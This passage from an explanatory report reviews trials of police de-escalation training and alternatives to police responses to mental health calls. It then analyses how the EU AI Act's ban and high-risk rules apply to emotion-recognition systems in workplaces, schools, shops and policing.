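In *The Impact of Training on Use of Force by Police*, Sanders, Bancroft and colleagues (2024) tested a different course in Avon and Somerset, in south-west England. Officers spent two days role-playing situations such as a street fight, a domestic incident and an encounter with a vulnerable person. They took turns as the officer, the member of the public and the observer, and they could pause or rewind a scene.

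| | Louisville | Indianapolis | Avon and Somerset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers trained | 1,049 | 1,563 | 1,843 |
| Length of course | 16 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
| Groups trained in turn | 3 | 3 | 52 |
| Force | 28.1% fewer people subjected to it | 19.6% fewer people subjected to it | Officers 8.0 to 10.9% less likely to use it in a given week |
| Injuries to the public | Down 26.3% | Down 25.2% | Down about a third |
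| Injuries to officers | Down 36.0% | No significant change | No significant change |

The percentages for force are not directly comparable. Officers in Avon and Somerset must report handcuffing a cooperative person as force, and such cases made up 27% of the reports. Louisville counted only force beyond a simple control hold, or force that led to an injury or a complaint of one. Sanders and colleagues found a 14% fall when they counted only physical force, such as restraints and strikes.

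### What the trials cannot exclude

Each American trial randomised the order of only three groups, which allows just six possible orders. Even if the course did nothing, the order used would look the most favourable of the six about one time in six. The statistical tests produce much smaller probabilities because they treat every district and month as further evidence, which makes the results look more certain than the random order alone could justify.

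Falling arrests also make the results harder to interpret, because officers mostly use force while arresting people. Arrests fell by 11.5% in Louisville as the training rolled out and by 15.3% in Indianapolis. If officers were simply doing less police work, force would have fallen without any improvement in how they treated people. Engel and colleagues therefore tested whether force fell by more than arrests did. In Louisville it did, but only by a lenient statistical standard. In Indianapolis, they estimated that the course itself reduced force by between 5.0% and 19.6%. The larger figure is right if the course persuaded officers to make fewer needless arrests, and the smaller one is closer if arrests fell for other reasons, such as the staff shortage.

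Louisville also tightened its rules on traffic stops in August 2019 and on use of force in October 2019, while the training was under way. The month effect accounts for such changes only if they affected trained districts and those still awaiting training equally. New limits on traffic stops, for example, might matter more in districts where officers stop many cars. The results also varied between districts, and use of force rose in two of the eight.

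The trial by Sanders and colleagues had a different weakness. Avon and Somerset trained officers in the order their annual refreshers fell due, which is not truly random. Officers trained later had been very slightly less likely to use force beforehand, but the analysis adjusted for this. One advantage over the American results is that a fall in arrests can't explain the drop in use of force, because arrests across Avon and Somerset rose by 4.4% during the trial.

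All three trials relied on the police's own reports of force. A course that teaches officers to avoid force may also make them less willing to report minor uses of it. The fall in injuries doesn't rule this out, because the injury figures come from the same reports. Researchers could check by comparing body-camera footage from trained officers and officers still waiting for training, or hospital records from their districts.

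The trials also can't show how long the effect lasts, because once the last group has taken the course, no untrained group is left for comparison. Engel and colleagues report that police use of force in Indianapolis was still 18.3% lower after a further 18 months, but every district had been trained by then, so something else could have kept it down. Sanders and colleagues say their design can't identify longer-term effects.

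The evaluators were not fully independent. The same team ran both American trials, and the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, designed the English course and employs two of the researchers who tested it. CrimeSolutions rates ICAT "Effective" based on the Louisville trial alone. Even so, injuries to the public fell by a quarter or more in all three places, with two different courses in two countries. The courses probably reduce force, though by less than the Louisville figure suggests.

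### Why New Orleans looks different

Part of the disagreement may be due to chance. Nemschoff's margin of error makes a fall as large as Louisville's unlikely, but it does not rule out one as large as Avon and Somerset's. Police use force so rarely that many studies are too small to detect a change. Engel told the Police Executive Research Forum that her earlier study of a campus police department included too few uses of force to show whether ICAT had any effect.

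Nemschoff looked mainly at mental health calls, while the three trials counted force in every kind of encounter, and their main results don't separate out people in crisis. A course could reduce force in arrests for theft or drunkenness without helping someone who is hearing voices. So the evidence for police training is stronger for conflict in general than for mental health crises.

New Orleans may also have had less to gain from CIT training because its police, under an agreement with the federal government, had already rewritten their rules on force and trained officers to step in when a colleague was behaving badly. These reforms applied to all officers, whether CIT-trained or not. Training a whole department might also work better than training a minority, because colleagues then expect the same behaviour. In Indianapolis, officers who thought their colleagues supported the ICAT skills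 reported using them more often with people in crisis, though only 32% of officers thought their colleagues did.

Neither role-play nor officers' attitudes seem to explain why force fell in Indianapolis while CIT has had no clear effect on it. The CIT course includes nine hours of role-play, and the Indianapolis course had none. CIT reliably improves officers' attitudes, whereas many of the gains in attitude in Indianapolis had faded within four months. Fewer than half of the Indianapolis officers said the course had taught them anything new, and about a fifth of those who answered the later survey could not remember its decision-making model. Only 34% of the officers invited answered that survey, so the figures are rough. Even so, a police force that relies on officers' opinions of their training could easily overestimate or underestimate its effect on the use of force.

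Oklahoma City police officers record which calming tactics they tried whenever they use force. Researchers coded more than 2,200 of these reports by hand, according to the National Policing Institute's *Building the Evidence Base on De-escalation Training for Law Enforcement*. These records are better than a survey, but they omit every encounter in which the tactics prevented the use of force.

### Sending someone other than a police officer

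Some cities send unarmed mental health workers or trained volunteers instead of police, and others pair them with an officer. Nemschoff summarises three studies of unarmed teams, by Dee and Pyne (2022), Davis and colleagues (2025) and Ba and colleagues (2025). They found fewer arrests, less crime, better access to services, and responses to calls that might otherwise have gone unanswered. Dee and Pyne (2025) studied paired teams and found large reductions in involuntary psychiatric detention but no effect on arrests or crime.

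Arrests fall with unarmed teams partly because social workers can't arrest anybody. Recorded crime may fall for a similar reason, since an officer who isn't there can't write up a trespass. But a person who avoids a night in a cell for trespassing is still spared a real harm, even if their behaviour was the same.

The reduction in detentions may come from having a clinician at the scene. An officer who doubts whether someone is safe may take them to hospital to be sure, while a clinician can ask more questions and may be confident enough to leave them at home. To know whether that confidence is justified, researchers would need to follow the people left at home and count those who later harmed themselves.

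These results don't show that unarmed teams could replace police everywhere. Dispatchers tend to keep these teams away from calls that sound dangerous, so they may get the easier cases. A review by Kane and colleagues, described by Rogers and colleagues, compared CIT with mobile crisis units and with mental health staff based at police stations and courts. It found no clear evidence that any one approach was best across the outcomes it considered, although CIT had better results for reoffending and mental health. All of these approaches also need somewhere to send people. An officer who recognises a crisis and handles it well may still have to take the person to a cell if no clinic will accept them.

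### When software makes the call

None of these trials tested an emotion detector. Officers acted on calls or on what they noticed themselves, so there is no direct evidence on how trained officers respond to an automated alert.

The alert's wording may matter a great deal. Rogers and colleagues note that the characteristics of a call strongly predict whether officers will later use force. If a dispatcher passes on "aggression detected", officers arrive with a conclusion the microphone can't support. With "loud voice on platform 2 for 20 seconds, no video", they would know what the device measured and could assess the situation when they arrive.

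The courses teach officers to treat their first impression as provisional. An officer who stands back, waits and asks a question gets new evidence before deciding what to do. Most of the software in earlier sections scores a few seconds of sound or video without interacting with the person. A designer could copy part of the officers' method by having the system collect more evidence before it alerts anyone, and cancel the alert if the person calms down. Waiting is more suitable when someone is shouting than when someone is on a train track, where a delay could be fatal.

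Training can also slightly lower the threshold for sending officers, which is how likely a real threat must be to justify the response. If training cut the harm of an armed response by a quarter, the threshold in the station example would fall from 10/30, or 33%, to 7.5/27.5, or about 27%. An alarm confirmed by one reviewer has only a 3% chance of being real, so it still would not justify sending officers. Sending an unarmed worker for a friendly check lowers the threshold to about 5%, so on these invented numbers, who is sent matters much more than how well the officers are trained.

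Researchers have begun to use emotion sensors on officers during police training. In 2026, 11 serving Canadian officers took part in a virtual-reality scene with a person showing signs of early psychosis. The scene could calm down or escalate depending on what the officers did. A mask recorded their facial muscle activity, and a wearable sensor tracked signals such as heart rate and sweating. Their hearts beat faster during the scene than before it. In the version that could end calmly, officers who drew their weapons tended to show facial muscle patterns that the researchers interpreted as negative feeling.

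These are early results from only 11 officers, and a tense face may just mean concentration. But an officer's state should be easier to measure than a stranger's, because a trainer can record the same officer when calm, compare the two readings, and ask afterwards how the officer felt.

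## The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the AI Act, bans software that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A police force in the EU would therefore have to check whether it could legally put emotion sensors on its officers at work. Outside workplaces and schools, the Act permits this software but classes it as "high-risk", and the duties for that class don't start until December 2027. Since August 2026, organisations have also had to tell people when they use such software on them.

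Companies and regulators consult the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) for the details of the ban. These guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### What counts as emotion recognition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Because the definition includes intentions, it covers software that judges whether somebody is about to attack. The Commission also reads "emotions" broadly, so a company can't avoid the rules by saying that its product detects an angry attitude rather than an emotion.

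The AI Act counts data about a person's face, voice, walk, heartbeat and way of typing as biometric, even if the data can't identify anyone. EU data protection law counts such data as biometric only if they can. Written words aren't biometric data under the Act, so its definition of emotion recognition covers software that infers sadness from the rhythm of someone's typing but not software that infers it from the content of a message.

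The Act also excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, and obvious expressions such as a smile, a frown or a raised voice. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile, but using it to infer that a newsreader is happy is emotion recognition. If Willesden Green station had been in the EU, its raised-arm alert would have fallen outside the definition as a report of raised arms and probably inside it as a sign of aggression, even with the same camera and software. The legal distinction is close to the one between detecting an event and inferring a state of mind.

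### The ban at work and in schools

Article 5(1)(f) bans selling or using AI systems to infer emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons. The article doesn't mention biometric data or intentions, but the European Commission reads both into it to match the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems. Under this reading, the ban excludes systems that infer emotions from text but covers those that use biometric data to predict what someone intends to do. A company could challenge either part of this interpretation in court.

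A workplace can be a shop, a stadium, a car or a video call, and the ban protects volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Education institutions include vocational schools and universities. A school can't require its pupils to use a language app that reads their emotions, though a pupil may choose to use the same app at home. Software for online exams may track where a student looks but may not infer that the student is anxious.

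The Commission also accepts some uses in training. A call centre may analyse its staff's voices to help them improve if the results never reach the people who decide on promotions, and a drama school may do the same in role-play if the results can't affect grades. Article 5(1)(f) contains no such exception, so anyone who uses it is relying on the Commission's opinion.

The medical exception is narrow. It covers devices used for therapy only if they have the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. It also covers tools that help autistic employees or students, or improve access for blind or deaf people. It doesn't cover software for detecting burnout or depression among staff.

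"Safety" means protecting life and health, so an employer can't use the exception to prevent theft or fraud. Even where lives are at stake, the European Commission expects the employer or school to show an explicit need, check that no less intrusive method would work, and limit how long the system runs and whom it covers. It suggests getting a written expert opinion first. An employer may not monitor stress in general, but may monitor it where a stressed worker would be in specific danger, for example when operating dangerous machinery, and may not use the readings to judge the worker's performance.

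### High-risk systems and the duty to inform

Annex III of the Act lists emotion recognition among its high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give as examples a police body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" to assess whether someone is likely to fight, and concert cameras used to direct guards to wherever the audience's mood is turning aggressive. Even a smartwatch that reports its wearer's mood only to the wearer would be high-risk.

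Companies that develop high-risk systems must manage their risks, use suitable data, keep technical documents and state how accurate the systems are. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and the system's design must help those people stay aware of automation bias. A system remains high-risk even if a human reviews its output. A developer can claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people by automatically evaluating their personal characteristics or behaviour. Scoring a passer-by for anger would probably count as profiling.

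Article 50 sets out the duty to inform people. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that an organisation must give clear notice no later than a person's first exposure to the system. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*, the duty also applies to software that analyses recordings afterwards, and the notice can take any form. Another firm, Stephenson Harwood, points out that notice doesn't make an otherwise illegal system legal.

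The duty to inform people doesn't apply to systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes. People whose emotions the police analyze with software under this exception may never find out, so they have little chance to complain about a mistake.

### Limits on predicting crime

Article 5(1)(d) separately bans AI systems that use only profiling or personality traits to assess a person's risk of committing a crime. Lawmakers wanted the authorities to judge people on what they actually do. The European Commission gives the example of a police force that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

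The ban doesn't apply to software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Commission treats software that flags "reasonably suspicious dangerous behaviour" in a crowd as permitted, provided that a person meaningfully reviews the flag. The ban also doesn't cover systems that predict where crimes will happen or locate gunshots by sound, because they don't assess individuals.

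The ban is harder to apply to facial expressions. A reviewer can verify from the video that a man has pulled out a knife, but a nervous face is not a fact linked to a crime. A system that ranked airport passengers by how nervous they looked would be much closer to what the ban covers than one that looked for weapons.

### What applies in December 2026

An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The National Law Review reports that the amendment delayed the duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III by 16 months, less than a week before they were due to start.

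| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in schools | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling or personality | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in products such as medical devices | 2028 |

Until December 2027, a shop can use emotion recognition on its customers if it posts a sign on the door, and the Act does not require it to show that the system works. The delay may also matter after that date, because the Act in its original form exempts high-risk systems already in use when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply eventually.

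A company that breaks one of the Article 5 bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports the same maximum fine for the newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI-made sexual images of people who haven't consented.

No authority appears to have announced a fine or an investigation under the emotion recognition ban. This could mean that companies are obeying it, or that nobody is checking. National authorities enforce the ban, and outsiders can't easily see an employer's software. The Commission's enforcement powers, which began in August 2026, apply to general-purpose AI models. The unit that evaluates those models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

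### Five systems under the rules

| System | Banned? | High-risk from December 2027? | Notice required now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop robot that looks for would-be robbers | Probably not, if it ignores staff | Yes | Probably |
| School microphone that detects aggression | Yes, unless the safety exception applies | Only if the exception applies | Only if the exception applies |
| Call centre that reads callers' voices | No | Yes | Yes |
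| Pain app | No | Not as emotion recognition | No |
| Chatbot that reads text | No | Not as emotion recognition | Only that the user is talking to an AI |

A robot that judges from customers' faces and movements whether they are about to rob the shop infers intentions from biometric data, so it is an emotion recognition system. The shop is also a workplace, but the European Commission writes that a supermarket or bank may use cameras to conclude that somebody is about to commit a robbery if it makes sure that no employees are tracked and has sufficient safeguards. The first condition would be hard to meet with a patrol robot, which passes the same cashiers all day.

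The Commission's supermarket example deals only with the ban on inferring emotions, but the robot also predicts a crime. Private companies usually fall outside the crime-prediction ban unless they act for the police, hold public powers or have a legal duty to make such predictions. But the Commission says that in the ordinary business uses it has in mind, any link to crime is "purely accidental and secondary", which poorly describes a robot built to spot robbers. The shop would be legally safer if the robot reported a drawn weapon instead of a suspicious face.

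The school microphone is the clearest case for the ban. One of the Commission's examples of emotion recognition is a system that infers from a student's voice that he is furious and about to become violent. A school could claim the safety exception, because a fight threatens health, but it would have to show that the device was necessary and that a less intrusive method, such as a teacher in the cafeteria, would not be enough. The many false alarms in ProPublica's test would make that hard to show.

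A microphone that reports only loud screams, which is how Axis Communications describes its software, would probably be legal in the same school corridor. One that measures the general mood and noise of a whole room might be too, since the Commission doesn't count this as inferring a particular person's emotions. A manufacturer could therefore make a banned detector legal by changing what it reports. This would be an improvement if staff treated the alert only as a report of a noise, but it would change little if they still took it as a sign of aggression.

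A call centre may analyse its callers' voices, for instance to pass an angry customer to a more experienced agent, but it may not analyse its agents' voices. Because both are on the same call, the software has to keep the two sides apart. The company must also make sure managers don't use the callers' anger scores to rate the agents who took the calls. A recorded sentence at the start of the call could serve as the required notice to callers.

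The emotion recognition rules don't apply to PainChek, the pain app, because pain is a physical state. The Act treats a medical device as high-risk only if an outside body has to certify it, and makers of devices in the lowest-risk class normally certify their own. The high-risk duties therefore probably wouldn't apply to the app as long as it stayed in that class. If its developers added a score for fear or agitation, that part would count as emotion recognition.

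A chatbot that looks for suicidal thoughts in typed messages is outside the definition too, but adding voice calls could bring the company under the rules. The European Commission's draft notes that AI companions might count as high-risk if they infer emotions from voice or video. A voice chatbot would presumably be covered if it listened for a trembling voice, but not if it turned speech into text and judged only the words.

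### The lawmakers' reasons

Lawmakers added the ban during negotiations over the law, which the Commission had proposed in 2021 without it. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* calls the ban "a welcome addition".

The Act's introductory text gives three reasons for its rules on emotion recognition. The first is the weak science. The text lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as key shortcomings, which match three of the four tests in "Emotional Expressions Reconsidered", a paper the Commission cites in its guidelines. The second is that the technology can lead to discrimination, as the studies of smiling Black faces suggest, and intrudes on privacy and freedom of thought. The third is the unequal power between employers and workers and between schools and students.

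Weak science and unequal power are both reasons to restrict emotion recognition, but they support different laws. If the concern is weak science, the rules should depend on accuracy and apply everywhere. A more accurate detector would not solve the problem of unequal power, since an employer who could really read his workers' feelings might be worse than one who only thinks he can. The Act's ban follows the second reason but covers only workplaces and education institutions, though power is unequal in other places too.

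### A ban that depends on place and data

The ban does not depend on how well the software works. A supermarket may not use even an excellent emotion detector to check whether its cashier is happy, but it may use a poor one on its customers.

There is a good argument for drawing the line between employees and customers. A customer is in the shop for a few minutes and can go elsewhere, while the cashier is there all day and needs the job. Suppose the software checks her every half hour during an eight-hour shift and wrongly reports anger in 5% of checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report per shift is 1 − 0.95^16, or about 56%, compared with 5% for a customer checked once. In practice the errors would not be independent. Someone whose resting face the software misreads as stern might get a false report almost every day, while her colleague never gets one.

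The distinction between kinds of data is harder to defend. A school in the EU may not use a pupil's voice to infer that she is in despair, but the ban doesn't stop it from scanning her essays and chats for the same thing, as Gaggle does in American schools. Words are probably better evidence of distress than tone of voice, so accuracy alone could justify treating them differently. But reading a pupil's private messages is at least as intrusive as listening to her voice, and the school has the same power over her either way. Data protection law still limits such scanning.

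The high-risk duties come closer to regulating accuracy, but they set no minimum accuracy and don't specify the ground truth for measuring it. A company could report only its software's results on posed photographs, where FaceReader did far better than on videos.

Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead. In the station example, the detector is right about 95.0% of the people, but a useless system that never raises an alarm is right about 99.99% of them. The rules would do more good if developers had to publish the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate separately, measured in the kind of place where customers will use the system and against what people later did or said they felt.

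### Police and border uses

The most common complaint about the ban is probably that it doesn't extend to policing and migration. The Act bans using emotion recognition to judge call-centre staff, for example, but permits it in police body cameras. Like an employee, a man stopped by the police or a woman applying for asylum can't walk away, and a wrong reading may harm them far more than a bad performance review would. An intervention needs stronger evidence the more harm it does when mistaken, so the law should be strictest where a false alarm can lead to an armed response or a deportation.

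The Act also lists lie detectors and similar tools as high-risk when police or border authorities use them. The European Commission's draft includes software that uses expressions lasting a fraction of a second to judge the credibility of a suspect's answers. The Commission treats detecting lies and recognising emotions as different purposes, but accepts that a lie detector may use fear as a proxy for deception.

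The safeguards for these uses are weaker than for face matching. When software identifies somebody from a distance by their face, the Act generally requires at least two people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for the police and border authorities. The Act has no such rule for software that reports that somebody looks aggressive. This seems the wrong way round, because reviewers have no equivalent of a photograph to check an inferred intention against.

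Supporters of the law can fairly answer that high-risk status doesn't authorise anything. The police still need a basis in national law, and data protection law may forbid a use that the AI Act allows. Member states can also pass laws that protect workers more strongly than the Act. A ban on police use would rule out any future tool that helped officers calm people down, but nobody has shown that such a tool exists, and lawmakers could have banned these uses until somebody did.

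### Whether the exceptions are in the right place

The ban could block useful tools. Software that noticed depression in a worker's voice might get him help sooner, but the European Commission treats such a system as illegal at work. The loss is limited, because the worker can still use an app of his own choosing, and a doctor may use emotion recognition when examining him. The ban stops his employer from listening for depression, but many workers would hide their distress if they knew the employer was listening. If somebody developed a reliable tool, the Commission could consider it in the regular reviews of the list of bans that the Act provides for, but changing the list would take new legislation.

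The exceptions may also permit poor tools. Fatigue detectors are outside the definition even when they analyse eyelids and mouths as emotion software does, so the Act's rules on emotion recognition set no standard for them. This is defensible for drivers because testers can check a drowsiness alarm against whether the driver's eyes close or the car leaves its lane. But it gives companies a reason to relabel emotion software as detecting physical states, and "stress" and "lack of attention" fall somewhere between a physical state and an emotion.

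The Commission's documents leave this boundary unclear. In 2025 it wrote that employers may not monitor stress levels in general. Its 2026 draft puts sensors that monitor police officers' fatigue or stress for health and safety outside both the ban and the high-risk list. The two positions are compatible if the danger of police work counts as an explicit need, but then firefighters, nurses and bus drivers have a similar claim. A police force using such sensors should probably limit them to training or dangerous duties and keep the data away from anyone who decides on promotions.

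### Britain and Illinois

Britain has no equivalent ban. In October 2022 its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations about software that analyses emotions and said it had yet to see any that satisfied data protection law. The AI Act's ban would not have covered Network Rail's estimates of passengers' emotions, because the passengers were not at work, but in the EU the company would now have to tell passengers it was using such a system.

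Since 2020, Illinois has required employers who use AI to analyse an applicant's video interview to tell the applicant beforehand, explain how the AI works and get the applicant's consent. In the EU, consent would not make emotion recognition in an interview legal. The Illinois rule lets applicants who don't mind the software agree to it, but those who need the job may feel unable to refuse. The EU's lawmakers had this imbalance of power in mind.
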